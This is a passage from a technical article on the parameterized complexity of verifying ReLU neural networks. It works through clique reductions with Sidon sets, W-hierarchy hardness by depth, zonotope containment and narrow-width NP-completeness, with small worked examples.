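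The solution is to number the vertices so that the sum x + y identifies the pair. A Sidon set has this property. It is a set of positive integers in which all sums of two elements, including an element added to itself, are different. In 1944, Mian and Chowla described a greedy way to build one, which starts with 1 and keeps adding the smallest new number that creates no repeated sum. After 1 and 2, the number 3 fails because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2, so the next element is 4. The set continues with 8, 13, 21, 31.

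The n-th of these numbers is O(n³). A candidate a fails only if a + b = c + e or 2a = c + e for some b, c and e already in the set, and this excludes at most about n³ candidates when the set has n elements. Powers of two also form a Sidon set, but the network's weights would then have as many digits as the graph has vertices.

Each vertex v receives its own number ω(v) from the set. The network adds up two kinds of narrow spike:

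- for each vertex v of colour c, a node spike in the input x_c. With t = x_c − ω(v), it is max(0, 8t + 1) − max(0, 16t) + max(0, 8t − 1). This equals 1 at t = 0 and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8.
- for each edge between a vertex u of colour r and a vertex v of colour c, an edge spike in the sum x_r + x_c. With t = x_r + x_c − ω(u) − ω(v), it is max(0, 4t + 1) − max(0, 8t) + max(0, 4t − 1). This equals 1 at t = 0 and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4.

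Every spike uses three neurons, so a graph with |V| vertices and |E| edges gives 3(|V| + |E|) neurons. The vertex numbers are at least 1 apart, so node spikes of the same colour don't overlap and together add at most 1 to the output f. The edge spikes for each pair of colours also add at most 1, because the sums are different integers. There are k colours and k(k − 1)/2 pairs of colours, so f is at most k + k(k − 1)/2.

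If the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, setting every input to the number of its vertex reaches this maximum. Conversely, suppose some input gives f > k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1. Then every colour and every pair of colours must contribute more than 0, since the others could not make up for a 0. So every input lies within 1/8 of the number of some vertex of its colour. For any two colours, the sum of the inputs lies within 1/4 of the sum of those two vertex numbers. It also lies within 1/4 of the sum for some edge, because the edge contribution is positive. These two sums are integers less than 1/2 apart, so they are equal, and in a Sidon set equal sums come from the same pair. The two vertices are therefore the ends of that edge. Since this holds for every two colours, these vertices form a clique.

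The maximum of f is thus k + k(k − 1)/2 if there is a clique, and at most k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 if there is none.

### The reduction on a graph with three colours

Take red vertices A and B, green vertices C and D, and blue vertices E and F, numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 in that order. Let the edges be these:

| Edge | A–D | B–C | A–E | B–F | C–E | D–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the vertex numbers | 9 | 6 | 14 | 23 | 17 | 21 |

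The only clique with all three colours is A, D, E. The network has three inputs x, y and z for red, green and blue, and 3 · (6 + 6) = 36 neurons. Its maximum should be 3 + 3 = 6.

| Input (x, y, z) | Node spikes | Edge spikes for x + y, x + z, y + z | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8, 13) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 |
| (1.05, 8, 13) | 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 5.2 |
| (2, 4, 13) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 5 |
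| (3, 6, 11) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The input (1, 8, 13) represents the clique. Moving x slightly away from 1 lowers the output, but it stays above 5 and the input still represents the same three vertices. The input (2, 4, 13) represents B, C and E, and its output is one lower because B and E are not joined. If we delete the edge D–E, the graph has no such clique and the maximum drops to 5.

The last row shows why the node spikes are necessary. The inputs 3, 6 and 11 correspond to no vertices, but their pairwise sums, 9, 14 and 17, correspond to the edges A–D, A–E and C–E, which do not form a triangle. With three colours, any choice of one edge for each pair of colours gives three equations in three unknowns, and these always have a real solution. A network with only edge spikes would therefore accept almost every graph.

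Numbering the vertices from 1 to 6 in order also fails. B, C and F would be 2, 3 and 6, with pairwise sums 5, 8 and 9. B–C and B–F are edges, but C–F is not. D and E are joined and also sum to 9, so the network would wrongly classify B, C and F as a clique.

### Why one input per colour matters

Setting the bias of the output layer to 1 − k − k(k − 1)/2 makes positivity equivalent to the existence of a clique. For k = 3, the bias is −5, so the output reaches 1 if there is a clique and never exceeds 0 otherwise. Since N is polynomial in the number n of vertices and d = k, a verifier running in ρ(d) · N^(o(d)) time, for any function ρ, would solve Multicolored Clique in ρ(k) · n^(o(k)) time.

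This step depends on the number of inputs growing at most linearly with k. A simpler design could avoid Sidon sets by giving each pair of colours an additional input that encodes the edge between them. For k = 10, it would need 55 inputs instead of 10. This design would still prove W[1]-hardness but exclude only N^(o(√d)) time. Froese and colleagues describe keeping the growth linear as the main difficulty of their construction.

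### Removing the biases

The network above uses biases to position each spike. Froese and colleagues show that the problem stays just as hard when every bias is 0. They use a technique called homogenization, which adds one more input y and multiplies each bias by y. When y = 1, the new network computes the same function as the old one.

Negative values of y cause trouble. Consider the single spike max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3), which reaches 1 at x = 2. If we subtract 1, the output is never positive. Replacing every bias b by b·y gives

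max(0, x − y) − 2·max(0, x − 2y) + max(0, x − 3y) − y.

At x = 0 and y = −1, the three neurons contribute 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 and the last term contributes +1. The output is therefore 1, which changes the answer to positivity from no to yes. Replacing y with |y| in every bias would restore the symmetry, but computing |y| before the first hidden layer takes an additional layer.

Froese and colleagues therefore replace each bias b with b·y in the first hidden layer and with b·|y| in all later layers, including the output layer. The network can form |y| from two extra neurons, max(0, y) and max(0, −y). In the example, the last term becomes −|y|, and the output at (0, −1) is now −1, as it should be.

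This works because the three terms of a spike add up to 0 if we drop the max from each neuron, as in (x − 1) − 2(x − 2) + (x − 3) = 0. Changing the sign of both x and y changes the sign of each neuron's input. For any input u, max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u, and these differences cancel over a whole spike. So the new network has the same output at (x, 1) and at (−x, −1).

Multiplying the input of a network without biases by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can rescale any input with y ≠ 0 to make y equal 1 or −1 without changing the sign of the output. At y = 0, the neurons of each spike cancel and the output is 0. The new network can therefore produce a positive output exactly when the old one can. It has k + 1 inputs, so d still grows in proportion to k.

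The previous section's argument about small input sets works for any bias-free network and does not increase the number of inputs. The lower bound therefore also applies to verifying local robustness, where the allowed inputs form a small box around one photograph.

### What the reduction proves

Positivity for networks with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs d, so it is not fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT = W[1]. Under ETH, no algorithm solves it in ρ(d) · N^(o(d)) time for any function ρ. Listing regions takes w^d · poly(N) time for one hidden layer, so under ETH its exponent is optimal up to a constant factor. The conference version by Froese and colleagues states the hardness result for one hidden layer, and the extended version of September 2026 adds W[ℓ−1]-hardness for networks with ℓ layers.

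The W[1]-hardness holds without ETH. The bound on the exponent assumes ETH, but the k × k Clique Hypothesis can replace it because the reduction from Clique keeps k almost unchanged.

We can also apply the network construction directly to the graphs in that hypothesis, although no published paper does this. Each graph is an instance of Multicolored Clique with k vertices of each colour and fewer than k⁴ edges, so the network's size is polynomial in d. A verifier that ran in 2^(o(d log d)) · poly(N) time would decide the instance in 2^(o(k log k)) time and refute the hypothesis. So if the hypothesis holds, exact verification would need d^(Ω(d)) time even on networks whose size is polynomial in the number of inputs.

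Each hidden neuron in the hard networks has a constant number of non-zero weights, and the weights are integers bounded by a polynomial in the size of the graph. Froese and colleagues conclude that sparse connections and small weights do not make the problem easier, even with one hidden layer. The construction does need a wide hidden layer, with three neurons for every vertex and every edge.

Froese and colleagues also give an upper limit on the problem's hardness by placing it in W[P], a class that contains the whole W-hierarchy and lies inside XP. W[P] is defined like W[t] but without a limit on the circuit's depth or weft. A problem is in W[P] exactly when every "yes" answer has a certificate of at most ρ(d) · log N bits that a program can check in ρ(d) · poly(N) time. The usual certificate for positivity, the state of every neuron, is too long because it needs one bit per neuron.

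A shorter certificate describes a region by d + 1 of its corners. Each corner is the intersection of d hyperplanes, so it takes d indices to specify. A region may extend to infinity and have too few corners, so the proof first cuts it off with a very large box whose 2d sides count as additional hyperplanes. The average of the corners lies inside the region. The program evaluates the network at that point, finds which neurons are active and solves one linear program. For d = 3 and 1,000 neurons, the certificate has 12 indices of 10 bits each, or 120 bits instead of 1,000.

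Positivity with one hidden layer lies somewhere between W[1] and W[P], but Froese and colleagues do not know whether it belongs to any W[t] or whether it is W[2]-hard.

### The same question about zonotopes

The lower bound also settles a problem in geometry called zonotope containment, which asks whether one zonotope lies inside another. The zonotope generated by vectors a₁, …, aₙ is the set of all sums t₁a₁ + … + tₙaₙ with every tᵢ between 0 and 1. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate a square. The problem arises in robotics and control, where engineers use zonotopes to describe the states a system might reach.

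In a bias-free network with one hidden layer, we can absorb the size of each output weight into the neuron's own weights, so that every output weight is 1 or −1. The network then computes one sum of terms max(0, wᵢ·x) minus another. Let Z⁺ be the zonotope generated by the weight vectors wᵢ of the neurons with output weight 1, and Z⁻ the zonotope generated by the rest.

For a fixed direction x, the largest value of x·z over all points z of Z⁺ is the sum of max(0, wᵢ·x), attained by setting tᵢ = 1 where wᵢ·x is positive and tᵢ = 0 elsewhere. The network's output at x is therefore how much further Z⁺ extends than Z⁻ in the direction x, multiplied by the length of x. If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, the output is never positive. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a hyperplane separates that point from Z⁻, and the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, pointing to that point's side, gives a positive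 output. Deciding Positivity is therefore equivalent to deciding whether Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻.

For example, the network max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) compares the segment from the origin to (1, 1) with the unit square. The segment is a diagonal of the square, so the output is never positive. If we change the first neuron to max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), the segment's endpoint moves to (2, 1), outside the square, and the output at (1, 0) is 2 − 1 = 1.

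Kulmburg and Althoff proved in 2021 that zonotope containment is coNP-hard. Froese and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that this implied their result that positivity with one hidden layer is NP-hard, though their proof from Positive Cut is more direct. Neither proof establishes how hard the problem is when d is small. The obvious algorithm for containment lists the O(n^(d−1)) corners of the inner zonotope and uses a linear program to check whether each lies in the outer one.

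At the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, Froese, Grillo, Hertrich and Skutella posed the open problem of whether such zonotope questions are fixed-parameter tractable in d. The reduction from Multicolored Clique shows that containment is not, assuming FPT ≠ W[1]. The reduction must use networks without biases, because the correspondence with zonotopes holds only for those. Assuming ETH, it also rules out algorithms that run in ρ(d) · N^(o(d)) time, so listing corners is essentially optimal.

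Another part of the open problem concerned the point of a zonotope furthest from the origin. Finding this point corresponds to measuring a network's robustness by its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. If all output weights are 1, the network's slope on each region is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, which is a corner of the zonotope. The Lipschitz constant is then the distance from the origin to the furthest corner.

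According to Froese and colleagues, several independent papers from 2026 proved that this problem is W[1]-hard too. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved it for Euclidean length, while Cao, Qi and Wang, and separately Das and colleagues, proved it for the L_p-norm for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. The problem takes polynomial time when p is infinity, where length is the largest absolute coordinate, and is fixed-parameter tractable in d when p is 1, where length is the sum of the absolute coordinates.

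For networks with output weights of both signs, Froese and colleagues use the spikes from the clique reduction to show hardness for all these norms at once. They add an input y and shift every original input by T·y, where T = k + k(k − 1)/2, so that changing y moves along all spikes simultaneously. If there is a clique, some point lies on the rising side of T spikes, each contributing a slope of 8T in the direction of y, for a total of 8T². If there is none, at least one contribution is missing at every point, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 8T² − 8. With three colours, T = 6 and the two values are 288 and 280.

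### The constant in the exponent

ETH rules out an exponent of √d or d/log d, but not one of d/2 or d/100. With 1,000 neurons in one hidden layer and ten inputs, w^d is 10^30 steps, which is out of reach, but a method that took w^(d/2) steps would finish in under twelve days at a billion steps per second. Froese and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm achieves an exponent of c·d with a constant c below 1.

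Even under a stronger hypothesis about cliques, the reduction from Multicolored Clique could not rule out a running time of about w^(d/2). A dense graph with n vertices has close to n²/2 edges, and each edge needs three neurons, so the width w grows as n². Trying every choice of k vertices takes at most n^k steps, or roughly w^(k/2). Even if this were the fastest possible algorithm for Multicolored Clique, the reduction would prove only that verification needs an exponent of about d/2. Closing the gap by raising the lower bound would require a network with close to n neurons instead of n², or a reduction from a different problem.

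## What does each added layer cost?

The clique network in the previous section has one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues show that for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, positivity for networks with ℓ layers, ℓ−1 of them hidden, is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs d. Each added hidden layer therefore raises the hardness result by one level of the W-hierarchy.

The proof for two or more hidden layers is simpler than the clique reduction, because a network with enough layers can evaluate a Boolean formula directly. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a formula with t alternating levels of AND and OR, with AND outermost, can be true when exactly k of its n variables are true. Dominating Set is an example with t = 2, where each vertex has a variable and a clause containing the variables for that vertex and its neighbours.

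### From k numbers to a formula

The network has k inputs, and each holds the index of one variable set to true. For every input and every variable, the first hidden layer computes a node spike as in the clique reduction, using the numbers 1 to n in place of the vertex numbers.

Each later layer evaluates one level of the formula. Let S be the sum of the values that enter a gate.

- An OR is max(0, S) − max(0, S − 1), which equals S up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. It is positive exactly when at least one of its values is positive.
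- An AND of m values is max(0, S − m + 1). Since no value exceeds 1, it is positive only if all m values are positive. For three values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 it gives 0.4, and for 1, 1 and 0 it gives 0.

The outermost AND needs no hidden layer, because the output layer can compute S − m + 1 and only the sign of the result matters. This leaves one hidden layer for the spikes, so a formula with t levels needs t hidden layers.

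In a small example, the graph is a path of four vertices, numbered 1 to 4, and the problem is to find a dominating set of size k = 2. The clauses are (z₁ or z₂), (z₁ or z₂ or z₃), (z₂ or z₃ or z₄) and (z₃ or z₄). The network has two inputs, 24 neurons for the spikes and 8 for the clauses. Its output is the sum of the four OR values minus 3.

| Input | OR values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
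| (2.05, 3) | 0.6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| (2.5, 3) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Vertices 2 and 3 dominate the path, but vertices 1 and 2 do not, because vertex 4 has no chosen neighbour. An input of 2.5 corresponds to no vertex, and (3, 3) chooses only one vertex. Choosing fewer than k vertices is fine because no clause contains a "not". If fewer than k true variables satisfy the formula, we can make more variables true until there are k, and the formula stays true.

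### Odd levels

This construction proves W[t]-hardness only for even t. At odd levels the innermost gates are ANDs. If only k variables are true, an AND of more than k different variables is always false, so only small ANDs matter, and these do not add a level of difficulty. In formulas with only negated variables, the same thing happens at even levels, because an OR of more than k different negated variables is always true. Downey and Fellows proved a theorem, restated in *Model-Checking Problems as a Basis for Parameterized Intractability*, that without negation each odd level above the first is only as hard as the even level below it, and that with only negated variables each even level is only as hard as the odd level below it.

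For odd t ≥ 3, Froese and colleagues therefore start from formulas in which every variable is negated. This creates two difficulties. First, setting fewer variables to true now makes the formula easier to satisfy, so the network has to check that the inputs represent k different variables. For each input, it adds a term that reaches 1 only when the input is a whole number from 1 to n. For every two inputs x and y, it adds the term min(1, |x − y|). The output can be positive only if all these terms are close to 1.

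The other difficulty is that a positive value no longer means "true". An innermost AND of negated variables is max(0, 1 − S), where S is the sum of the variables' spikes. If an input is 5 + 1/32, the spike for z₅ is 0.75. Then z₅ counts as true, so an AND that contains "not z₅" should be false, but it can have the value 0.25. An OR of four such values would reach 1.

Froese and colleagues solve this by treating a value as true only if it exceeds 1 − ε, where ε = 1/(M + 1) and M is the largest number of values entering any OR. For M = 3, the threshold is 3/4. A positive output then requires every input's spike to exceed 3/4, so a false innermost AND stays below 1/4, and an OR of three false ANDs stays below 3/4. The next AND is steeper than before and computes max(0, (S − m + ε)/ε), which is 0 unless every value entering it exceeds 3/4. Values of 1 and 0.9 give 0.6, while 1 and 0.74 give 0.

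### What a higher level means

W[t]-hardness for larger t does not by itself imply a longer running time. Under ETH, no algorithm runs in ρ(d) · N^(o(d)) time for one hidden layer, and the same bound holds for every larger fixed number of layers. Froese and colleagues prove the bound for deeper networks by extending the clique network with layers that pass its output on unchanged.

Adding layers weakens the assumption needed to show that verification is not fixed-parameter tractable. The result requires FPT ≠ W[1] for one hidden layer, but only the weaker assumption FPT ≠ W[t] for t hidden layers. An FPT algorithm for Clique would refute FPT ≠ W[1] but not necessarily FPT ≠ W[2], so verifying networks with two hidden layers could still be hard.

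Adding a second hidden layer makes a larger difference for some other questions. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer computes the zero function, or whether it computes a convex function, but both questions are W[1]-hard in d for networks with two hidden layers. The reduction applies one more neuron, max(0, f), to the output f of the clique network. If there is no clique, the result is zero everywhere. Otherwise it is positive in only some places and bounded, so it isn't convex, because a nonconstant convex function can't be bounded.

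Injectivity also gets harder. As mentioned earlier, it is fixed-parameter tractable in d for one hidden layer. For two or more, Froese and colleagues add an input t to a network f and consider

h(x, t) = t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x)).

If f(x) ≤ 0, h increases with t. If f(x) > 0, t = f(x) and t = −f(x) both give h = −f(x). The network that outputs x and h(x, t) is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive. This makes deciding whether a network with ℓ ≥ 3 layers is not injective W[ℓ−2]-hard.

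### One input and many layers

We can also fix the number of inputs and let the depth grow. Froese and colleagues show that the problem is hard even with a single input, because one real number can encode which k variables are true. The variables are now numbered from 0 to n − 1, and each base-n digit of the input is the number of one true variable.

Suppose n = 10, k = 3 and the input is 472. For each a from 1 to 9, two neurons in the first hidden layer compute the step

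max(0, 2(x − 100a + 1/2)) − max(0, 2(x − 100a)),

which is 1 if x ≥ 100a and 0 if x ≤ 100a − 1/2. Four of the nine steps equal 1, so their sum is the first digit, 4. The remainder 472 − 400 = 72 enters the next hidden layer, where steps at 10, 20, …, 90 give the digit 7. A third layer extracts the 2. The digits 4, 7 and 2 then become the inputs of the formula network described above.

The steps can give values that are not digits when the input is not a whole number. For instance, the first sum is 3.5 at 399.75. The construction still works, because the formula network has no positive output for any real inputs if the formula has no solution.

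The complete network has k + t + 1 layers. Since t is fixed and can be any level above 1, positivity with one input is W[t]-hard for every t when the parameter is the number of layers. It is also NP-hard, because k can be arbitrarily large. By contrast, when d is the parameter and the number of layers is fixed, hardness is known only up to level ℓ − 1. The construction uses about 2n neurons per layer for the digits, so it doesn't cover networks of constant width.

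Because ℓ grows only linearly with k, ETH also rules out ρ(ℓ) · N^(o(ℓ)) time for any function ρ. Listing the linear regions takes w^(ℓ−1) · poly(N) time when the network has one input, so the best exponent is proportional to ℓ. A network with one input and ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each can have on the order of 10^20 regions.

When the network has a single input variable, the problem is in W[P]. Each linear region is an interval, and a certificate can describe it with two choices per hidden layer, one for each end of the interval. Each choice either keeps that end from the previous layer or picks a neuron whose switching point becomes the new end. With ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, this takes about 200 bits, whereas recording the state of every neuron takes 10,000 bits.

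### Surjectivity

A network with one output is surjective if its output takes every real value. If the network also has only one input, a program can decide this in polynomial time, however many layers there are. A continuous function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces takes every real value exactly when it goes to +∞ at one end and −∞ at the other, so the program only has to check the two ends.

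Setting all biases to 0 keeps only this behaviour at the ends. Let f₀ be the function the network then computes. Froese and colleagues use an earlier result that f is surjective exactly when f₀ is. With one input, f₀ is surjective exactly when f₀(1) and f₀(−1) are non-zero and have opposite signs, so two evaluations of f₀ are enough. The example from the first section, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) − 1/2, becomes −max(0, x), which is −1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. The original function is therefore not surjective, which is consistent with its maximum of 1/2.

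With two inputs, the problem is NP-hard, and it is W[t]-hard for every t when parameterized by the number of layers. This is because f₀ now depends on a direction in the plane, and these directions form a circle instead of two points. Homogenization, the bias-removal technique from the previous section, can therefore encode a one-input network with biases as a two-input network without biases. For this to work, Froese and colleagues first modify the digit network so that its first-layer steps fall back to 0 for large inputs. The new network has a negative output at (0, 1). Because it has no biases, it is surjective exactly when it also has a positive output somewhere.

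If the number of layers is fixed and d is the parameter, surjectivity is W[ℓ−1]-hard, just like positivity.

### Inputs and layers together

The exponent must grow in proportion to d if ℓ is fixed, and in proportion to ℓ if d is fixed. A running time of N^(ℓ+d) would meet both conditions, so they don't prove that the exponent must grow like (ℓ − 1)d, as it does for enumeration. For ℓ = 11 and d = 10, ℓ + d is 21, while (ℓ − 1)d is 100.

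Froese and colleagues exclude this possibility by distributing the digits over several inputs. If each of d inputs holds k/d digits, the network can extract them in parallel and needs only about k/d + t + 1 layers. They choose d close to √k, which makes ℓ close to √k as well, apart from the constant t + 1. For k = 100 and t = 2, there are 10 inputs with 10 digits each and 13 layers. Since (ℓ + d)² is then proportional to k, ETH rules out an algorithm running in ρ(ℓ, d) · N^(o((ℓ+d)²)) time, because it would solve the weighted satisfiability problem in ρ′(k) · n^(o(k)) time for some function ρ′.

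Enumeration has an exponent of (ℓ − 1)d, which is never larger than (ℓ + d)². The bound matches enumeration in the sense that an exponent quadratic in ℓ + d is always enough, and no smaller order of growth is enough for all networks. Some combinations of ℓ and d need an exponent much smaller than (ℓ + d)². With one input and 100 layers, for example, enumeration has an exponent of 99, while (ℓ + d)² is 10,201.

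These bounds on exponents assume ETH, but the k × k Clique Hypothesis can replace it. The circuit for Clique described in the first section can be written as a formula at level 3 whose innermost ANDs contain one negated variable each, so the reduction applies and k does not change. The paper appeared before the reported refutation and does not discuss this replacement. The NP-hardness and W[t]-hardness results do not depend on ETH.

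A similar construction shows more precisely how much running time each layer adds. The following derivation, which is not from the literature, assumes that satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length takes about 2^n time.

1. Divide the n variables of such a formula into k = (ℓ − 2)d groups of equal size, for some ℓ ≥ 3. Each group has B = 2^(n/k) possible assignments, which we number from 0 to B − 1.
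2. Let each of the d inputs hold ℓ − 2 digits in base B, one for each of its groups. Extracting them takes ℓ − 3 hidden layers, because the last digit is simply the remainder.
3. Use one more hidden layer for the spikes, which identify the assignment chosen for each group.
4. In the last hidden layer, compute an OR for each clause, over all group assignments that make the clause true. The output layer checks that every clause is true.

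The network has ℓ − 1 hidden layers, and its output is positive for some input exactly when the formula has a solution. For fixed k and large n, its width w is about 3kB, so w^k is 2^n times a constant. A verifier running in w^((1−ε)(ℓ−2)d) · poly(N) time, for some ε > 0, would solve the formula faster than the assumption allows, once (ℓ − 2)d is large enough for the poly(N) factor to be insignificant.

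So in the worst case the exponent is between about (ℓ − 2)d and (ℓ − 1)d, and each added layer multiplies the running time by about w^d, which is about 10,000 for two inputs and layers of 100 neurons. For two hidden layers, the exponent is between d and 2d. For one hidden layer, the lower bound is 0, so this argument does not show whether an exponent below d is possible.

### An earlier link between layers and a hierarchy

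Froese and colleagues describe bounded-depth ReLU networks and the W-hierarchy as "so far rather unrelated" areas of research, which somewhat understates earlier work that they cite. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) had already linked the number of layers to levels of a similar hierarchy in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. To test the common belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones, they measured how hard it is to answer questions about a network's decisions, such as whether changing at most k features of a given input would change the network's yes-or-no answer.

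The W(Maj) hierarchy uses circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute such a gate. For five inputs, S of which are 1, the gate is max(0, S − 2) − max(0, S − 3), which is 0 for S ≤ 2 and 1 for S ≥ 3. Barceló and colleagues proved that, with k as the parameter, the question about changing features is W(Maj)[t]-hard for networks with 3t + 3 layers and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. They assume that the number of digits in each weight grows at most logarithmically with the number of neurons.

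Their inputs are Boolean, and the number of inputs, d, is unlimited. If d were the parameter, the question would be fixed-parameter tractable, since a program could try all 2^d combinations of input values. The hardness result of Froese and colleagues depends on real-valued inputs, each of which can represent any of n variables.

Froese and colleagues also need fewer layers to reach W[3]-hardness. Positivity is W[3]-hard with 4 layers, while the result of Barceló and colleagues implies W[3]-hardness for their own question with 12. This implication holds because, according to *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (2014), W[t] is contained in W(Maj)[t]. The same source states that the two classes are equal for t = 1.

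Barceló and colleagues have an upper bound for every fixed depth, so they can compare deep networks with shallow ones. They show, for example, that their question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6 if all levels of the W(Maj)-hierarchy are different. Froese and colleagues can't yet draw such a conclusion for verification with a fixed number of layers and d as the parameter, because they have not placed that problem in any W[t].

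An open question is whether positivity with ℓ layers also belongs to W[ℓ−1], which would make it complete for that class. If it does, and if the levels of the W-hierarchy are different, no FPT algorithm could convert every network with ℓ layers into an equivalent one with ℓ − 1 layers. A proposed first step is to place the problem in a finite level of a related hierarchy based on threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1.

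## Is a narrow network easier to verify?

All the hard networks so far have wide layers. The standard reduction from 3-SAT uses at least one neuron per variable, and the clique network uses three for every vertex and edge. The one-input network in the previous section also needs about 2n neurons per layer to read the digits of its input. These reductions don't show whether verification is hard when the width is fixed at, say, 4 and only the number of layers grows.

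Narrow networks can compute complicated functions if they are deep enough, so such networks might not be easy to verify even though only four numbers pass from each layer to the next. *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (2020) cites a construction by Hanin and Sellke in which ReLU networks of width n + m approximate any continuous function with n inputs and m outputs. For one input and one output, width 2 is therefore enough.

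*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mostly settles this question for networks with exact rational weights and a single input between 0 and 1. Deciding whether some input gives an output of exactly 0 takes polynomial time at width 1 and is NP-complete at width 4.

### Width 1

With one neuron per layer, each layer computes max(0, a·h + b) from the previous layer's output h. This function is monotone, and so is any composition of such functions. The network's largest and smallest outputs on an interval are therefore at the endpoints, so we can decide positivity on [0,1] by evaluating the network at 0 and 1. The output is 0 somewhere in [0,1] unless both values are positive or both are negative.

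With one input, a network of width 1 computes a function with at most three straight pieces. The inputs on which every neuron is active form one interval, and the function is a straight line there. On either side of that interval, some neuron outputs 0, so the later layers receive a constant. Bournez and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the whole function, and they prove a looser bound of 2L + 2 pieces for L hidden layers. More inputs don't make width 1 harder, because the first neuron receives a single weighted sum of them, and two linear programs find the range of that sum.

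At width 2 the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, so this approach no longer gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Storing an assignment in one number

As in the one-input network of the previous section, the digits of the input must encode the assignment, but now the network must read them with a constant number of neurons per layer. A neuron can serve as a register, which stores a number, because max(0, x) = x for every x ≥ 0, so it passes a non-negative number to the next layer unchanged.

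Binary digits are a poor choice for the encoding. The first binary digit of x jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so no network can output this digit correctly for every x. If x has exactly n binary digits, a steep ramp just below 1/2 would work, but it would have to fit in a gap that shrinks like 2^(−n).

Bournez and colleagues instead write x in base 4 and use only the digits 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment with digits a₁, …, aₙ becomes

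x = a₁/4 + a₂/16 + … + aₙ/4^n.

x lies between 1/4 and 1/2 if its first digit is 1, and between 3/4 and 1 if its first digit is 3. The gap from 1/2 to 3/4 contains no valid encoding, however large n is, so a function can rise from 1 to 3 there and still give the correct first digit for every valid encoding.

The construction uses three small networks, or gadgets:

- lead(x) reads the first digit. It is 1 up to x = 1/2, then 8x − 3 up to x = 3/4, and 3 from there on.
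- shift(x) = max(0, 4x − lead(x)) removes the first digit and moves the others one place to the left.
- test(e, p) subtracts 3/4 from p if e = 1 and p ≥ 3/4, and otherwise leaves p as it is. It requires e to be 0 or 1, and p to be at most 1/4 or at least 3/4.

Two neurons per layer are enough to compute lead, which equals min(3, max(1, 8x − 3)). One neuron carries x through both layers. In the first layer, the other neuron computes r = max(0, 8x − 4), so max(1, 8x − 3) = 1 + r. In the second layer, it computes s = max(0, 2 − r), so lead = 3 − s. The same method works for any chain of nested minima and maxima of affine functions of x, with one layer for each minimum or maximum. The test gadget first combines e and p into the single number e/2 + p/16 and then applies a function of this kind.

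### Checking the clauses with a second register

A second register, p, starts at 0 and records which clauses are false. The network processes the clauses one after another. For each clause it does the following:

1. Replace p by 3/4 + p/4. This puts a new digit 3 at the front, which marks the clause as not yet satisfied, and moves the older digits one place to the right.
2. Read the first digit of x. Set e = 1 if this variable makes one of the clause's literals true and e = 0 otherwise, and replace p by test(e, p).
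3. Move the digit a that it has just read to the end of x, by replacing x with shift(x) + a/4^n. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all n variables have had their turn.

After n turns the digits of x are back in their original order, ready for the next clause. At the end, p has one digit for each clause, which is 0 if the clause is true and 3 if it is false. So p is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

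Bournez and colleagues illustrate this with the clauses (y₁ or not y₂) and (not y₁ or y₂). They encode the assignment in which y₁ is true and y₂ is false as x = 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

| Step | Digit read | e | x afterwards | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clause begins | | | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| y₁ | 1 | 1 | 13/16 | 0 |
| y₂ | 3 | 1 | 7/16 | 0 |
| Second clause begins | | | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 13/16 | 3/4 |
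| y₂ | 3 | 0 | 7/16 | 3/4 |

The output 3/4 is 0.30 in base 4, so the first clause is true and the second is false. If both variables are true, x is 5/16 and the output is 0.

If y₁ is false and y₂ is true, the first clause is false and both literals of the second are true. After the first clause p is 3/4, and the second clause first changes it to 3/4 + 3/16 = 15/16. The first true literal lowers p to 3/16, and the second true literal leaves it there because test has a condition on p. A simpler gadget that computed max(0, p − 3e/4) would lower 3/16 to 0 and erase the record of the false clause.

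The network needs three neurons per layer, one for x, one for p and one for the gadgets' intermediate results. It has O(mn) layers for m clauses and n variables. Deciding whether some valid encoding makes the network output 0 is therefore NP-complete at width 3. Bournez and colleagues treat this as a baseline because three of them had already shown in 2025 that a width-3 network can carry out one step of a Turing machine on numbers encoded in this way.

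Each valid encoding represents exactly one assignment, so the reduction also preserves the number of solutions. Counting the valid encodings with output 0 is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Deciding whether more than half of the valid encodings give 0 is complete for PP, the corresponding class for majority questions. Adding a gadget that counts how many digits of p are 3 makes the network output the number of false clauses, so even approximating its smallest output is NP-hard.

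### Inputs that encode nothing

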